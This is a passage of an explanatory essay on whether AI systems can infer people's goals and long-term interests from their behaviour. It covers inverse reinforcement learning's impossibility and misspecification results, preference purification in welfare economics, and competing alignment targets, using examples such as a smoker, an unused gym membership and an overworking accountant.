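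In the main test, the diner can see that a Chinese restaurant is open. She walks past it until she can see that a Japanese one is closed, then turns back and eats Chinese food. The sensible conclusion is that she likes Japanese food best and Chinese food second. The combined method gave this conclusion a probability of 48 per cent. The same language model gave it 1 per cent when asked directly and 12 per cent when told to reason step by step. Two more elaborate prompting methods gave it less than 4 per cent, and raised the probability that she liked Chinese food best because that was what she finally ate.

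When the Japanese restaurant was open and she turned back anyway, the combined method gave the same hypothesis a probability of only 0.3 per cent and put 42 per cent on explanations such as random choice or convenience. The method's inferences therefore depended on what she had found out as well as where she went.

Newer language models may no longer make the mistakes that GPT-4o made when asked directly. The test is also easy because the diner was only missing a fact. Once an observer knows that she couldn't see the closed sign, her preference is fairly clear. If she had turned back because the Chinese food smelled good, the observer would also have to decide whether the smell had tempted her or reminded her of what she liked.

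Recordings of people thinking aloud could provide more realistic tests. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) analyses 144 recordings of people playing ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules players must discover. Players accepted only 15 false conclusions about how a game worked and later corrected 11 of them. They recovered from 916 of their 1,002 failed attempts. In games like these, an observer who took each failed attempt as a sign of what the player wanted would be wrong hundreds of times, but could often discover the mistake by watching a little longer.

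The recordings also include 57 occasions when players had not yet worked out a level's goal. On 36 of these, they had at least one candidate in mind. Methods that assume each person starts with one definite goal cannot describe a player at such a moment.

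## What behaviour alone cannot reveal

Shah and colleagues' system failed to learn people's biases and rewards together when it had no starting assumption, and a better network would not have solved the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that a person's behaviour alone cannot rule out any goal.

### Every goal fits every behaviour

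Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair, (p, R), where p is her planner and R is her reward function. They assume that the observer already knows her whole policy, π, so watching her for longer would teach him nothing. The pair is a possible explanation of her behaviour if the planner turns the reward function into that policy, written p(R) = π.

Suppose a woman pays for a gym membership every month and never goes. She may want to be fit but give in to present bias each evening, or she may plan perfectly and like owning a membership. She might even care only about learning the cello, and have a planner that makes her pay for the gym and stay at home whatever she wants. This last explanation is absurd, but it fits her behaviour as well as the other two. Any reward function can be made to fit any policy in the same way, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward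 function and returns that policy.

Researchers already knew about milder ambiguities in IRL. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change a person's preferences. Several reward functions may also fit a perfect planner's behaviour in one setting, but observing the planner in enough other settings can distinguish between them. New settings don't help when the planner is unknown, because a planner that ignores rewards can produce the observed behaviour in every setting.

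Bayes' rule doesn't remove the difficulty. To work out how likely the woman's behaviour is under a given goal, an observer has to average over the planners she might have:

P(π | R) = sum over all planners p of P(π | R, p) × P(p)

Her behaviour can't supply the starting probabilities, P(p). Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without further premises.

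An assistant that guesses a person's goals wrongly can serve her badly. Its regret is the reward she could have had minus the reward it gets for her. Adapting a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever the assistant does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible. Suppose it must either renew or cancel the gym membership, and each option is worth between −1 and 1 to the woman. The largest possible regret is 2, when the assistant picks an option worth −1 over one worth 1. If it always renews, it risks a regret of 2. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret is at most 1, half the largest possible, and no other rule can guarantee a lower expected regret. The theorem limits what an assistant can guarantee, but a sensible guess may usually do much better.

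### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Scientists often have several theories that fit the same data, and they tend to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether this principle, Occam's razor, would exclude the absurd explanations. They measured complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward function. By this measure, three absurd explanations are very simple. For the woman with the gym membership, they give these rewards:

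| Planner | Paying | Cancelling | Staying at home | Going to the gym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: follows a fixed policy whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy: picks the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Anti-greedy: picks the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

An assistant that believed the indifferent explanation would think that nothing it did could matter to her. If it believed the greedy one, it would keep paying and leave her at home. The anti-greedy explanation applies to everything she does, so an assistant that believed it would do some things that might seem sensible, such as cancelling the membership or getting her to the gym, but would also try to stop her from eating breakfast and looking both ways before crossing the road.

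Any explanation that fits her behaviour must produce her policy when its planner is run on its reward function, so it cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for that policy. The three absurd explanations are close to this minimum because each is that program plus a few lines, such as an instruction to give a reward of 1 when an action matches the policy and 0 otherwise.

Even a sensible explanation of behaviour can be rewritten with the opposite goals. One explanation is that the woman wants to be fit and has a planner with present bias. Another reverses the sign of every reward and gives her a planner that reverses the signs back before it plans. Both predict the same behaviour, and the second needs only a slightly longer program. Preferring the simpler explanation therefore does little to show whether she wants to be fit and often fails, or wants to be unfit and fails at that.

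Other measures of complexity have the same problem. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that counting a program's running time as well as its length makes little difference. Requiring a simple reward function still allows the indifferent explanation, whose rewards are all zero, and requiring a simple planner still allows the other two. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three but would allow mixtures of them, such as a woman who is indifferent on weekdays and greedy at weekends.

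### How much of this is proved

The proof that any goal fits any behaviour needs no special conditions, but the results about simplicity depend on the programming language used to measure it. Armstrong and Mindermann prove them for languages in which a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign or picking the action with the highest reward, take little code. Ordinary languages seem to meet this condition. But someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the sensible explanation, making that explanation the shortest. Researchers have not agreed on a definition of a reasonable language that would exclude this.

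Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones. They don't prove it, because "sensible" here means consistent with human judgments about rationality, which nobody has managed to formalise. They argue that a sensible explanation would have to record how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The explanation would also have to settle questions on which people disagree. In another study, American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

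The conjecture matters because a standard simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit of program. If the sensible explanation were twenty bits shorter than the absurd ones, it would start out about a million times as probable, and the proofs don't rule out a difference of that size. If it were thousands of bits longer, it would have almost no chance. One reason to doubt the conjecture is that the shortest program for a person's whole policy might combine her goals with her biases, so a sensible explanation might need little extra code. Even then, somebody would have to decide which parts of the program were goals and which were biases.

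### The assumptions people share

People often agree about each other's lapses. Most would probably guess that the woman with the unused membership means to exercise but never gets round to it. Similarly, the judges in Alanqary and colleagues' study recognised "paer" as a failed attempt at "pear". The theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. These "normative assumptions" concern which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small set of them, combined with enough data, would let a machine infer the rest.

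Methods that infer goals from behaviour already depend on such assumptions, including the Boltzmann rule and Shah and colleagues' starting assumption that people plan almost perfectly. Agreement between people makes these assumptions less arbitrary, but it helps most in easy cases. Nearly everyone would call "paer" a mistake, but two friends of a smoker might disagree about whether her mistake was giving up smoking to please her family or later having a cigarette.

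Looking inside a person's head would provide more evidence, but that evidence would also need interpretation. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a very strong hand. Only one unlikely hand could beat hers, but her opponent, Bob, has been playing very confidently. She stays in the game. She may want to win the money and trust the odds. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. These opposite goals lead to the same action. If her brain calculated the odds from the cards, this would suggest that she wanted the money. But to find that out, an observer would have to know which parts of her brain represented the cards and which represented Bob's behaviour.

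### When the observer knows the bias

An observer may know exactly how a woman plans, including how she discounts rewards and how noisy her choices are. Skalse and Abate show that even then, her behaviour may leave her reward function too uncertain to determine what would be best for her under a different discount function. An assistant meant to serve her long-term interest may need that information to work out what she would choose without present bias.

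In their gym example, a naive woman buys a membership and then goes home. Another woman could behave in the same way with very different rewards:

| | Woman who values fitness | Woman who likes having a membership |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for buying | −1 | 1 |
| Reward for exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Reward for being fit | 30 | 0 |
| Value of buying, judged at the start | 1 | 1 |
| Value of exercising, judged at the gym door | −1 | −1 |
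| Best plan without discounting | Buy and exercise | Buy and go home |

Going home is worth 0 to both women. The difference in value between the options at each decision is therefore the same for both, and the Boltzmann rule gives both women the same probability of making each choice, including each mistake. An observer could not tell them apart even after watching unlimited choices of this kind. Yet the woman who values fitness might be grateful for a push towards the gym, while the other would have no reason to be.

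The ambiguity arises because the Boltzmann rule depends only on differences in value between the actions available in one situation, so changing all their values by the same amount has no effect on behaviour. Such a change, called potential shaping, is harmless with exponential discounting because it preserves the ranking of all policies for a person with the same discount rate. Skalse and Abate define corresponding changes for people who discount in other ways. They prove that behaviour with Boltzmann errors determines a person's reward function only up to these changes, for both sophisticated planners (Theorem 6) and naive ones (Theorem 7). The theorems apply to episodic settings, which always end within a fixed number of steps. Resolute planners are harder to analyse because they may act differently in the same situation at different times.

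Theorems 8 and 9 cover all three kinds of planner, with any amount of noise. By Theorem 8, if two discount functions differ at some delay that could occur, there is an episodic setting in which, for every reward function, another produces the same behaviour under one discount function but different behaviour under the other. An observer who sees only the shared behaviour can't predict behaviour under the other discount function.

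Theorem 9 extends this to almost every episodic setting. The setting must be non-trivial, meaning that the person's choices affect her chance of reaching at least one later situation. The two discount functions must also differ in how much weight a reward loses over the first step. The gym example is non-trivial because the woman decides whether to enter. Her discount function halves a reward's weight after one step, so the theorem applies to any exponential discounter whose γ is not 0.5.

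The theorems guarantee that a rival reward function exists, but it may be an unlikely one. Few people enjoy owning a gym membership for its own sake, so an observer could reasonably favour the explanation that the woman values fitness. But this relies on a normative assumption about what people enjoy, because her behaviour fits both explanations equally well.

This problem also has sources other than present bias. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that none of the standard models can guarantee that a reward function will transfer to new circumstances, although Ng and Russell valued reward functions partly because they expected this. A reward function that perfectly explains a person's behaviour may recommend the wrong policy if her discount rate changes or her actions begin to have different effects.

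### When the model is slightly wrong

In practice, an observer's model of a person is always somewhat wrong. Researchers call this misspecification, and they disagree about how much harm a small error does.

How much error an observer can tolerate in a model of someone's choices depends partly on what the observer needs to know. According to Skalse and Abate, an observer who uses the Boltzmann model and needs only the best policy can tolerate many errors, as long as the person takes the best action more often than any other in every situation. A woman who wants to abstain but smokes nine days in ten breaks this condition. An observer who needs to rank all possible policies can tolerate only a wrong value of β. An observer who instead assumes that people choose perfectly can't tolerate any errors.

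In these results, any difference between two rankings counts as a failure, however slight. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) instead measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where the functions rank all policies identically, to 1, where their rankings are opposite. They found that even a tiny error in the discount rate can produce a distance of about 0.5, which they consider very large.

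When a choice brings a large gain and a large loss that nearly cancel out, a small error in estimating someone's discount factor, γ, can lead an observer to recommend the wrong option. Suppose a holiday would give a woman 899 units of pleasure now but take away 1,000 units one month later. Her monthly γ is 0.9, so the holiday is worth 899 − 900 = −1 to her, and she tends to turn it down. An observer knows how much pleasure it would give her now and works out from her choices that its overall value is −1. But he thinks her γ is 0.91, so he infers a later loss of only about 989. If he then learns her true γ, he will value the holiday at 899 − 890 = 9 and recommend it. If the gain and loss were larger but still nearly cancelled out, an even smaller error in γ would lead to the same mistake.

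Small errors in predicting what a person's actions lead to, or in measuring her behaviour, can do as much damage. If β is 1 and smoking is worth 0.01 more to a woman than abstaining, she smokes 50.25 per cent of the time, compared with 49.75 per cent if it is worth 0.01 less. An error of half a percentage point can therefore reverse the inferred preference. This may not matter if she is nearly indifferent, but the same choices could come from a strong preference and a very low β.

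A wrong β does no harm in Skalse and Abate's analysis, although Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating it was damaging. The results differ because Skalse and Abate assume the observer knows the person's whole policy and can offset a wrong β by rescaling all the rewards. An observer who overestimates β after seeing only a few choices may give too much weight to a single mistake.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, but they first prove that an observer can infer a badly wrong reward even when his model is arbitrarily close to the person's actual behaviour. Suppose an observer sees a woman set her thermostat to 19.37 degrees and wants to know whether she likes cool rooms. His model of her is almost perfect, except that it vastly underestimates how likely she is to choose a setting extremely close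 to 19.37 if she likes cool rooms. That range is so narrow that the error hardly affects his predictions of her behaviour overall. But it includes the one setting he saw, so he misses strong evidence that she likes cool rooms.

As Hong and colleagues point out, this requires an unlikely coincidence between the person's quirks and the data. They therefore look for conditions that exclude it. The main one, strong log-concavity, roughly means that a person's choices respond smoothly and consistently to her rewards. If chocolate becomes more rewarding to someone who already prefers it to vanilla, for instance, she shouldn't switch to vanilla. Under this condition, the expected error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the model:

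expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 ÷ c) × average error in the model

Here c measures how strongly the condition holds. The model's error is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A better model therefore lowers the limit on the error.

Hong and colleagues also bound the model's error when the observer assumes the wrong discount rate (γ), but this bound can still be very high. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, an assumed γ of 0.99 and a true γ of 0.9, the bound is 720. For comparison, if a person always makes the same choice and the observer expects them to decide by tossing a fair coin, the error is only 0.69.

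Hong and colleagues' experiments give more practical reassurance. In three small grids, simulated people were short-sighted or overestimated their control, and small errors in the model led to small errors in the inferred reward. The researchers also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. The players often misjudged gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the players, then moved the observer's model step by step from near-perfect play towards this policy. As they did so, the observer's estimate of where the players were trying to land improved steadily.

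Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues measure errors by the numerical distance between reward functions. A reward function with very small values is close to its negative by this measure, even though maximising one leads to the opposite behaviour from maximising the other. Skalse and Abate also object to the assumption that a single reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true. Hong and colleagues acknowledge both limitations, and warn that relying on their bound when its conditions fail could lead to catastrophic errors that nobody notices.

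The two sets of results are easier to reconcile given how much each observer already knows. In the experiments, the observer had to infer only one number, such as the position of the landing pad. Skalse and Abate allow almost any reward function, including those with large cancelling rewards, as in the holiday example. They suggest that a narrower range of reward functions might avoid some of their negative results, provided that it includes the true one. That is easy to ensure when the only unknown is the position of a landing pad, but much harder when the reward function must represent everything a person cares about.

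More data doesn't correct a wrong model of how people choose. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) gives error bounds for a method that assumes a version of the Boltzmann rule. The bounds cover errors in estimating the person's policy and in calculating values from it. If the person doesn't follow the rule, the method still produces a well-defined reward function, but it may not be theirs. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025), an individual researcher's working paper, studies a similar problem in RLHF. It argues that, without additional structure, a limited number of questions can't distinguish between two possible reward functions that differ only in the contexts where human feedback is misleading.

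### Words, regret and commitments

The woman who never goes to the gym might say that she wishes she did, or ask a friend to make her go. This is useful evidence, but the theorem still applies, because speaking is also an action. Under the greedy explanation, she could have a reward of 1 for saying that she wishes she went.

To learn more from her remark, an observer has to assume something about why people make such remarks. Suppose he starts by thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that she wants to exercise. If he assumes that 80 per cent of people who want to exercise would express regret, and that 20 per cent of the others would do so out of politeness, her remark raises that probability to 80 per cent. If he assumes both groups would express regret equally often, it stays at 50 per cent. Armstrong and Mindermann also caution that people's assessments of their own values can change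 with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

Offering a commitment can sometimes distinguish people who otherwise behave identically. Suppose the gym offers a discount worth 0.1 to members who bind themselves to exercise. The naive woman who values fitness expects to exercise anyway, so she values the binding membership at 1.1 and the ordinary one at 1. For the woman who just likes having a membership, the binding one is worth 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.6, so she prefers the ordinary one. But if the discount were worth 0.6, both would accept the binding membership, and an observer who inferred that both wanted to be fit would be wrong about the second woman.

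Combining sources of evidence can narrow the possibilities, but each source needs its own model. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) chooses informative feedback of several kinds from several environments and, following Jeon and colleagues, interprets all of it with the Boltzmann rule. If a person's statements and actions share a bias that the rule doesn't include, agreement between them may make an observer more confident in the wrong answer.

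### Helping without one exact goal

An assistant may be able to help without identifying a single reward function. Suppose it thinks the woman with the unused gym membership either has present bias, has forgotten she is paying, or wants to support a local business. Cancelling the membership could be a mistake if she has present bias or wants to support the gym. A week before the renewal date, the assistant could instead send a message offering to book a session, cancel or do nothing. This would be useful if she has present bias or has forgotten, and would take her only a few seconds if she wants to support the gym. Skalse and Abate similarly suggest planning methods that allow for errors in the inferred reward function.

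This works because the assistant considers only three explanations. If it also had to allow for the possibility that the woman is anti-greedy, and dislikes everything she chooses, it could not trust her reply to the message. Someone has to exclude that explanation, and no record of her behaviour can justify excluding it.

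## Which preferences count as a person's long-term interest

Defining a person's long-term interest as what she would choose when she isn't facing temptation takes sides between her preferences. It lets the woman who resolves on Sunday to give up smoking overrule the woman who lights a cigarette on Monday. The usual argument for doing so has four steps:

1. A person's wants conflict across time.
2. When they conflict, one set of wants has authority, meaning that it determines what is good for her.
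3. The set with authority is the one she holds when she is calm, informed and at a distance from temptation.
4. A helper should therefore serve that set.

Armstrong and Mindermann's proof implies that an observer needs some normative assumption to tell goals from errors. This argument provides one, but each of its steps is open to challenge.

### Whether the wants conflict

The Amsterdam snack experiment seems to support the first step, since most people who chose fruit a week ahead changed their choice when the day came. But whether the two choices conflict depends on how an observer describes the options.

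*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses a man called Joe, who picks whichever of cake and fruit a cafeteria displays more prominently. An economist who lists his options as "cake" and "fruit" will find him inconsistent. But Joe may see cake at the front and cake at the back as different options, and the same for fruit. His preferences among these four options don't contradict each other. In the same way, a cigarette after a bad day at work might be a different option from a cigarette that a smoker imagines on Sunday.

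This reply is too broad, because describing the options in enough detail would make anyone's preferences consistent. It also fits Joe better than the smoker, who describes both options as smoking and regrets having done on Monday what she ruled out on Sunday. Her regret and her own description of the options are good reason to accept that her wants conflict.

### Whether one set of wants has authority

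Some conflicts have a clear answer. Energy companies may sell the same product at different prices, and customers faced with complicated tariffs often fail to choose the cheapest. Infante and colleagues accept that such choices are mistakes, because the tariffs can be ranked objectively by price, whatever the customers think.

Other conflicts have no such ranking. In one experiment they cite, students choosing between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who received the mug first and could then sell it back valued it at $7.12. Both groups faced the same possible outcomes, so such a large difference seems irrational, but this doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. Similarly, people in Amsterdam ordered less healthy snacks for the following week if researchers asked them late in the afternoon. That also seems irrational, but it doesn't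 settle whether an apple is better than a Mars bar.

Both sets of wants may also leave some of a person's options unranked. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone choosing between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option without finding them equally good. If she found them equally good, a small payment for moving would decide her choice, but it might not. Such gaps may be common. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, cites a study of two experiments in which about half of the participants made choices that did not fit standard models of rational preference.

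The second step therefore holds for only some conflicts. An assistant that assumes one preference should prevail in every conflict will sometimes favor one without good reason.

### Whether the calm self is the right one

People who choose calmly and in advance often consider more of the consequences, and a smell or a craving is less likely to sway them. But a calm choice made in advance isn't always better informed. A man who decides in a warm kitchen to go running at five the next morning may know less about how cold it will feel than he will when the alarm rings.

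The philosopher Daniel Hausman defends a limited version of the third step. Joe is generally concerned about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, so Hausman infers that these matter more to him than the pleasure of sweets. In *'On the Econ within'*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) reply with a Joe who cares about his health and appearance but also about small pleasures, and who thinks people can stick too rigidly to their resolutions. He weighs all this in the cafeteria and chooses the cake. Later, when he is no longer hungry and sees his waistline in a mirror, he regrets the choice. But if he had been unable to afford the cake and had taken fruit instead, he might have regretted that while still in the cafeteria.

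The mirror and the counter both direct Joe's attention. Infante and colleagues point out that asking him which setting shows his true self may not help, because his answer may also depend on where he is when asked.

This objection is strongest when a person's regrets depend on the setting. It is weaker for a smoker who regrets smoking at home, at work and even with the cigarette in her hand, and who never regrets a day without one, because no single setting explains her regret. The case for her quitting rests on her preferring it in many settings, as well as on her being calm when she says so.

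People who plan ahead can also misjudge their long-term interests. An accountant might turn down dinners and holidays for thirty years so that she can work more and make her future more secure. She makes each decision calmly and well in advance, but at sixty, though comfortably off, she regrets the friendships and pleasures she missed. An assistant that treated her calm plans as her long-term interest would have helped her resist every impulse to go out.

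A defender of the calm self could reply that the accountant wasn't fully informed, because she didn't foresee her regret. But this replaces her calm preference with the one she would have had if she had known how her life would feel. Her regret at sixty isn't neutral either, because she already has the savings and may underestimate what they are worth to her.

Knowing what is good for someone doesn't by itself entitle a helper to bring it about, so the last step of the argument needs a further premise. Infante and colleagues note that Hausman accepts corrected preferences as a way to measure welfare, but has serious reservations about policies that exploit people's psychological weaknesses for their own good, because such policies reduce people's control over their choices.

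### Correcting choices for error

Behavioural welfare economists try to measure how well off people are when their choices are inconsistent. Their main method, preference purification, is to treat some choices as errors and reconstruct what the person would have chosen without them. In the version that Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein made popular, the errors come from limited attention, information, cognitive ability and self-control.

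Bernheim and Rangel (2009) proposed a more cautious method, which Infante and colleagues describe. It separates the objects a person chooses between from the ancillary conditions, which are features of the situation that may affect her choice but that a planner treats as irrelevant to her welfare. The planner ranks one object above another only if the conditions don't change the person's choice between them. If this leaves too many pairs unranked, the planner can delete suspect choices, meaning those the person made when something impaired her ability to take in information or do what she intended.

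For example, a woman might turn down cigarettes at home and at work but accept them at parties after three drinks. If all her choices count, the method doesn't rank smoking against abstaining. If the planner decides that alcohol impaired her and excludes her choices at parties, abstaining ranks above smoking. If she also smokes when sober, with her morning coffee, the planner has to decide whether a craving is an impairment too. Excluding a choice has the same effect on the evidence as giving it a β of 0 in the Boltzmann model, and both require judging which choices are lapses.

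Other economists assume that a stable preference exists and model what distorts it. In an example from Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker, a physician must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier answers to a survey about health risks were inconsistent. The physician fits a model to those answers in which people misjudge probabilities and give extra weight to losses, sets both distortions to zero, and chooses the treatment that ranks highest in the corrected model. Evans and colleagues' system could support the same kind of correction, because it estimates a person's discount rate separately from what she values.

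Infante and colleagues doubt that removing errors would always leave a consistent preference. They imagine SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and every published fact in his memory, but is otherwise just like Joe. He knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. But he may not know how to weigh health against enjoyment, since there may be no correct formula. If his reasoning favours neither option and he feels drawn to whichever is at the front of the display, he can take it without making a mistake. His choices would then depend on the display, as Joe's do.

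If a rational person had to have a complete ranking, SuperReasoner would have to fill the gap arbitrarily, and his choice would be poor evidence of what Joe wants. Infante and colleagues conclude that purification implicitly relies on an inner rational agent, trapped in a psychological shell that distorts its decisions. Nobody has shown that slow, deliberate thinking can produce complete and consistent preferences by itself, so identifying the inner agent with such thinking doesn't solve the problem.

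*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality (roughly, how a person reasons) from structural rationality (whether her attitudes fit together). On the structural account, purified preferences don't require a hidden agent who reasons perfectly. This answers the psychological objection, but coherence alone may not determine a single set of preferences. Joe would be coherent whether he always preferred cake or always preferred fruit. Purification looks more promising for someone like the regretful smoker, most of whose attitudes already agree.

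### Six things an assistant could align with

People who say that an assistant should do what its user wants may have very different things in mind. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six possible targets. Take a smoker who tells her shopping assistant to order the same as last week, when her groceries included cigarettes and a birthday cake for her son:

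- **Instructions:** The assistant does what she literally says, so it orders another birthday cake.
- **Expressed intentions:** It does what she means, so it leaves out the cake but orders the cigarettes.
- **Revealed preferences:** It does what her behaviour suggests she prefers, so it would order cigarettes even if she hadn't asked.
- **Informed preferences:** It does what she would want if she were rational and informed, which may or may not include cigarettes.
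- **Interests:** It does what is objectively best for her, so it has a reason to leave the cigarettes out.
- **Values:** It does what it morally ought to do, as she or her society defines this. It might order the cigarettes because adults are entitled to make such choices.

Gabriel uses the story of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold, to argue against literal obedience. Intentions are a better guide than literal instructions, but they can be misinformed or harmful. Revealed preferences have the same faults and can also reflect addiction or severe hyperbolic discounting. They may even reflect deprivation, since people with few opportunities can learn to want less. An assistant that learned from these people's choices could help keep them deprived.

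Informed preferences avoid many mistakes about facts and reasoning. But Gabriel points out that, on David Hume's view of reason, a perfectly informed and rational person could have any goal, including hurting herself. Some philosophers therefore add that a rational person's goals must be worthwhile, and would reject a life spent counting blades of grass at the expense of health and relationships. They disagree about which goals are worthwhile.

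An objective account of interests avoids some of this dispute by starting from goods such as health, security, education, relationships and autonomy. Gabriel thinks people disagree relatively little about these. That may be true, but the smoker's case also requires weighing them against each other, because her health is a reason to leave out the cigarettes and her autonomy is a reason to let her decide.

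Gabriel favours aligning AI with principles that combine several targets. One such principle would let people direct an assistant as they wish unless this would harm others. He argues that, because people hold different reasonable views, the main task is to find a fair way to choose these principles, not to discover the true moral theory. This approach helps with conflicts between people, but it leaves open what to do when one person's own preferences conflict and nobody else is at risk.

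### Three hard cases

The smoker and the accountant test the competing standards in opposite ways, because the smoker gives in too easily and the accountant plans too strictly. The philosopher Derek Parfit adds a change of values with the case of a young Russian nobleman who expects to inherit large estates and wants to give the land to the peasants. He fears that he will lose his ideals as he grows older, so he signs a document that will give the land away, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to refuse even if he later begs her to agree.

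Six standards for what would be best for these people are:

- **Undiscounted reward:** Add up everything the person values, with the same weight whenever it comes. In the gym example, buying a membership and exercising is worth −1 − 16 + 30 = 13, so she should exercise.
- **The earlier plan:** Do what the person decided in advance.
- **The informed self:** Do what she would want with full information and sound reasoning.
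- **Error-free choices:** Follow her choices after removing those that an identifiable impairment affected.
- **Well-being:** Promote what is good for her, whether or not she prefers it.
- **Opportunity:** Judge help by the range of options it gives her, without trying to recover a true preference.

Applied to the three cases, they suggest different answers:

| Standard | Smoker | Nobleman | Accountant |
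|---|---|---|---|
| Undiscounted reward | Quit, if the later harm outweighs the pleasure | Depends on whether his young or old values set the rewards | Work less, if the missed pleasures outweigh the security |
| Earlier plan | Quit, if she means Sunday's plan | Give the land away | Keep working |
| Informed self | Probably quit | Unclear, since both selves may be informed | Probably work less |
| Error-free choices | Quit, if cravings count as impairments | No ranking, since neither choice need be an error | Keep working, since she chose calmly |
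| Well-being | Quit, unless autonomy outweighs health | Perhaps keep the land | Probably work less |
| Opportunity | Have both cigarettes and help with quitting within reach | Unclear, since binding himself both uses and removes options | Keep evenings free to use as she likes |

Most of the standards favour quitting under fairly modest assumptions, so a helper may not need to decide which standard is right before offering the smoker support. The accountant's case is harder because two standards favour the plan she regrets. Those standards guard against impulses but not against excessive caution. Undiscounted reward works better here because it counts a dinner with friends at thirty as fully as a secure retirement.

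However, a helper needs to know the rewards before adding them up, and Skalse and Abate's results show that a person's behaviour may not reveal them precisely enough. Goals that extend over time are also hard to express as a sum of separate rewards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' examples are keeping a promise and living a life that makes sense as a story. A model can include such goals only if its description of each moment records the relevant history.

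None of these standards settles the nobleman's case, because he may make no mistake at either age. He isn't tempted in the way the smoker is, and more information might not make his younger and older selves agree. He also wants to give up the land for the peasants' sake, not for his own well-being. If the young man's plan binds the old one only because it came first, then a girl who resolves at fifteen never to have children should be bound by that at thirty-five. But if the old man's view wins because it is more recent, nobody could protect an ideal against their own later loss of conviction.

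### Against treating preferences as basic

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences aren't the most basic facts about what a person wants, which would make all these standards harder to apply. They criticise an approach they call preferentist, which combines four ideas: that people approximately maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, that rational agents maximise expected utility, that an assistant should satisfy its user's preferences, and that AI serving many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

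A preference only ranks one option above another. It doesn't include the person's reasons, and an observer who doesn't know them may apply the preference to the wrong situations. Suppose a dieter eats cake at her mother's birthday party. She may want some every day if she ate it because she loves cake, but none on an ordinary Tuesday if she ate it to please her mother.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three stages. First, a person evaluates the options by each of her values, such as health, pleasure and kindness. She then weighs these evaluations against each other where she can, which may leave some options unranked. Finally, she uses the resulting preferences to decide what to do. On this view, the weights can change with the occasion, so the dieter's choices at the party and on Tuesday may express the same values.

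Many of these values are what philosophers call thick concepts, such as "cruel", which describe something as well as judging it, unlike a thin concept such as "bad", which only judges. Li explains that a thick judgment is easier to assess because it includes some of the reason behind it. An assistant learns very little from "I want a cigarette", but it can infer from "I smoke because it's the only break I get" that the smoker might value a break without the cigarette.

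Asking for reasons still requires judgment, because people can rationalise a lapse as fluently as they can explain a principle. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to decisions made after longer deliberation. This would often help with impulsive choices, but not necessarily with the accountant's, which may have followed years of deliberation.

A learned reward function, which gives each outcome a single score, may be good enough when people buy groceries, plan a trip or do their maths homework, because they can usually say how much quality matters compared with cost, or comfort compared with time. It is less suitable for an assistant that helps with many parts of a person's life over many years.

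If someone's preferences change over such a period only because she has learned new facts, an assistant can aim for what she would want if she knew them already. But informed preferences don't settle cases like the nobleman's, in which the values themselves have changed. One proposal treats the person at each time as a separate individual and adds up what all these individuals want. It has to give each of them a weight, and the young nobleman and the old one would disagree about the weights. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that the proposal ignores what makes these individuals stages of one life.

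They propose instead to align a general assistant with society's ideal of a good assistant, and to use preferences as evidence of how to meet that ideal. A good assistant would admit uncertainty about what a person values. When she faces a hard choice, it would help her understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It would respect her values, which can take priority over an immediate request. It would also let those values change without manipulating them, and consider other people's interests.

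This describes the smoker's situation better than a single ranking does, but it doesn't settle what her assistant should do. She may value both her health and her freedom to ignore advice about it, and the assistant still needs a standard for when a value should outweigh a request. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave such standards to negotiation among the people they affect.

### When the assistant changes the goal

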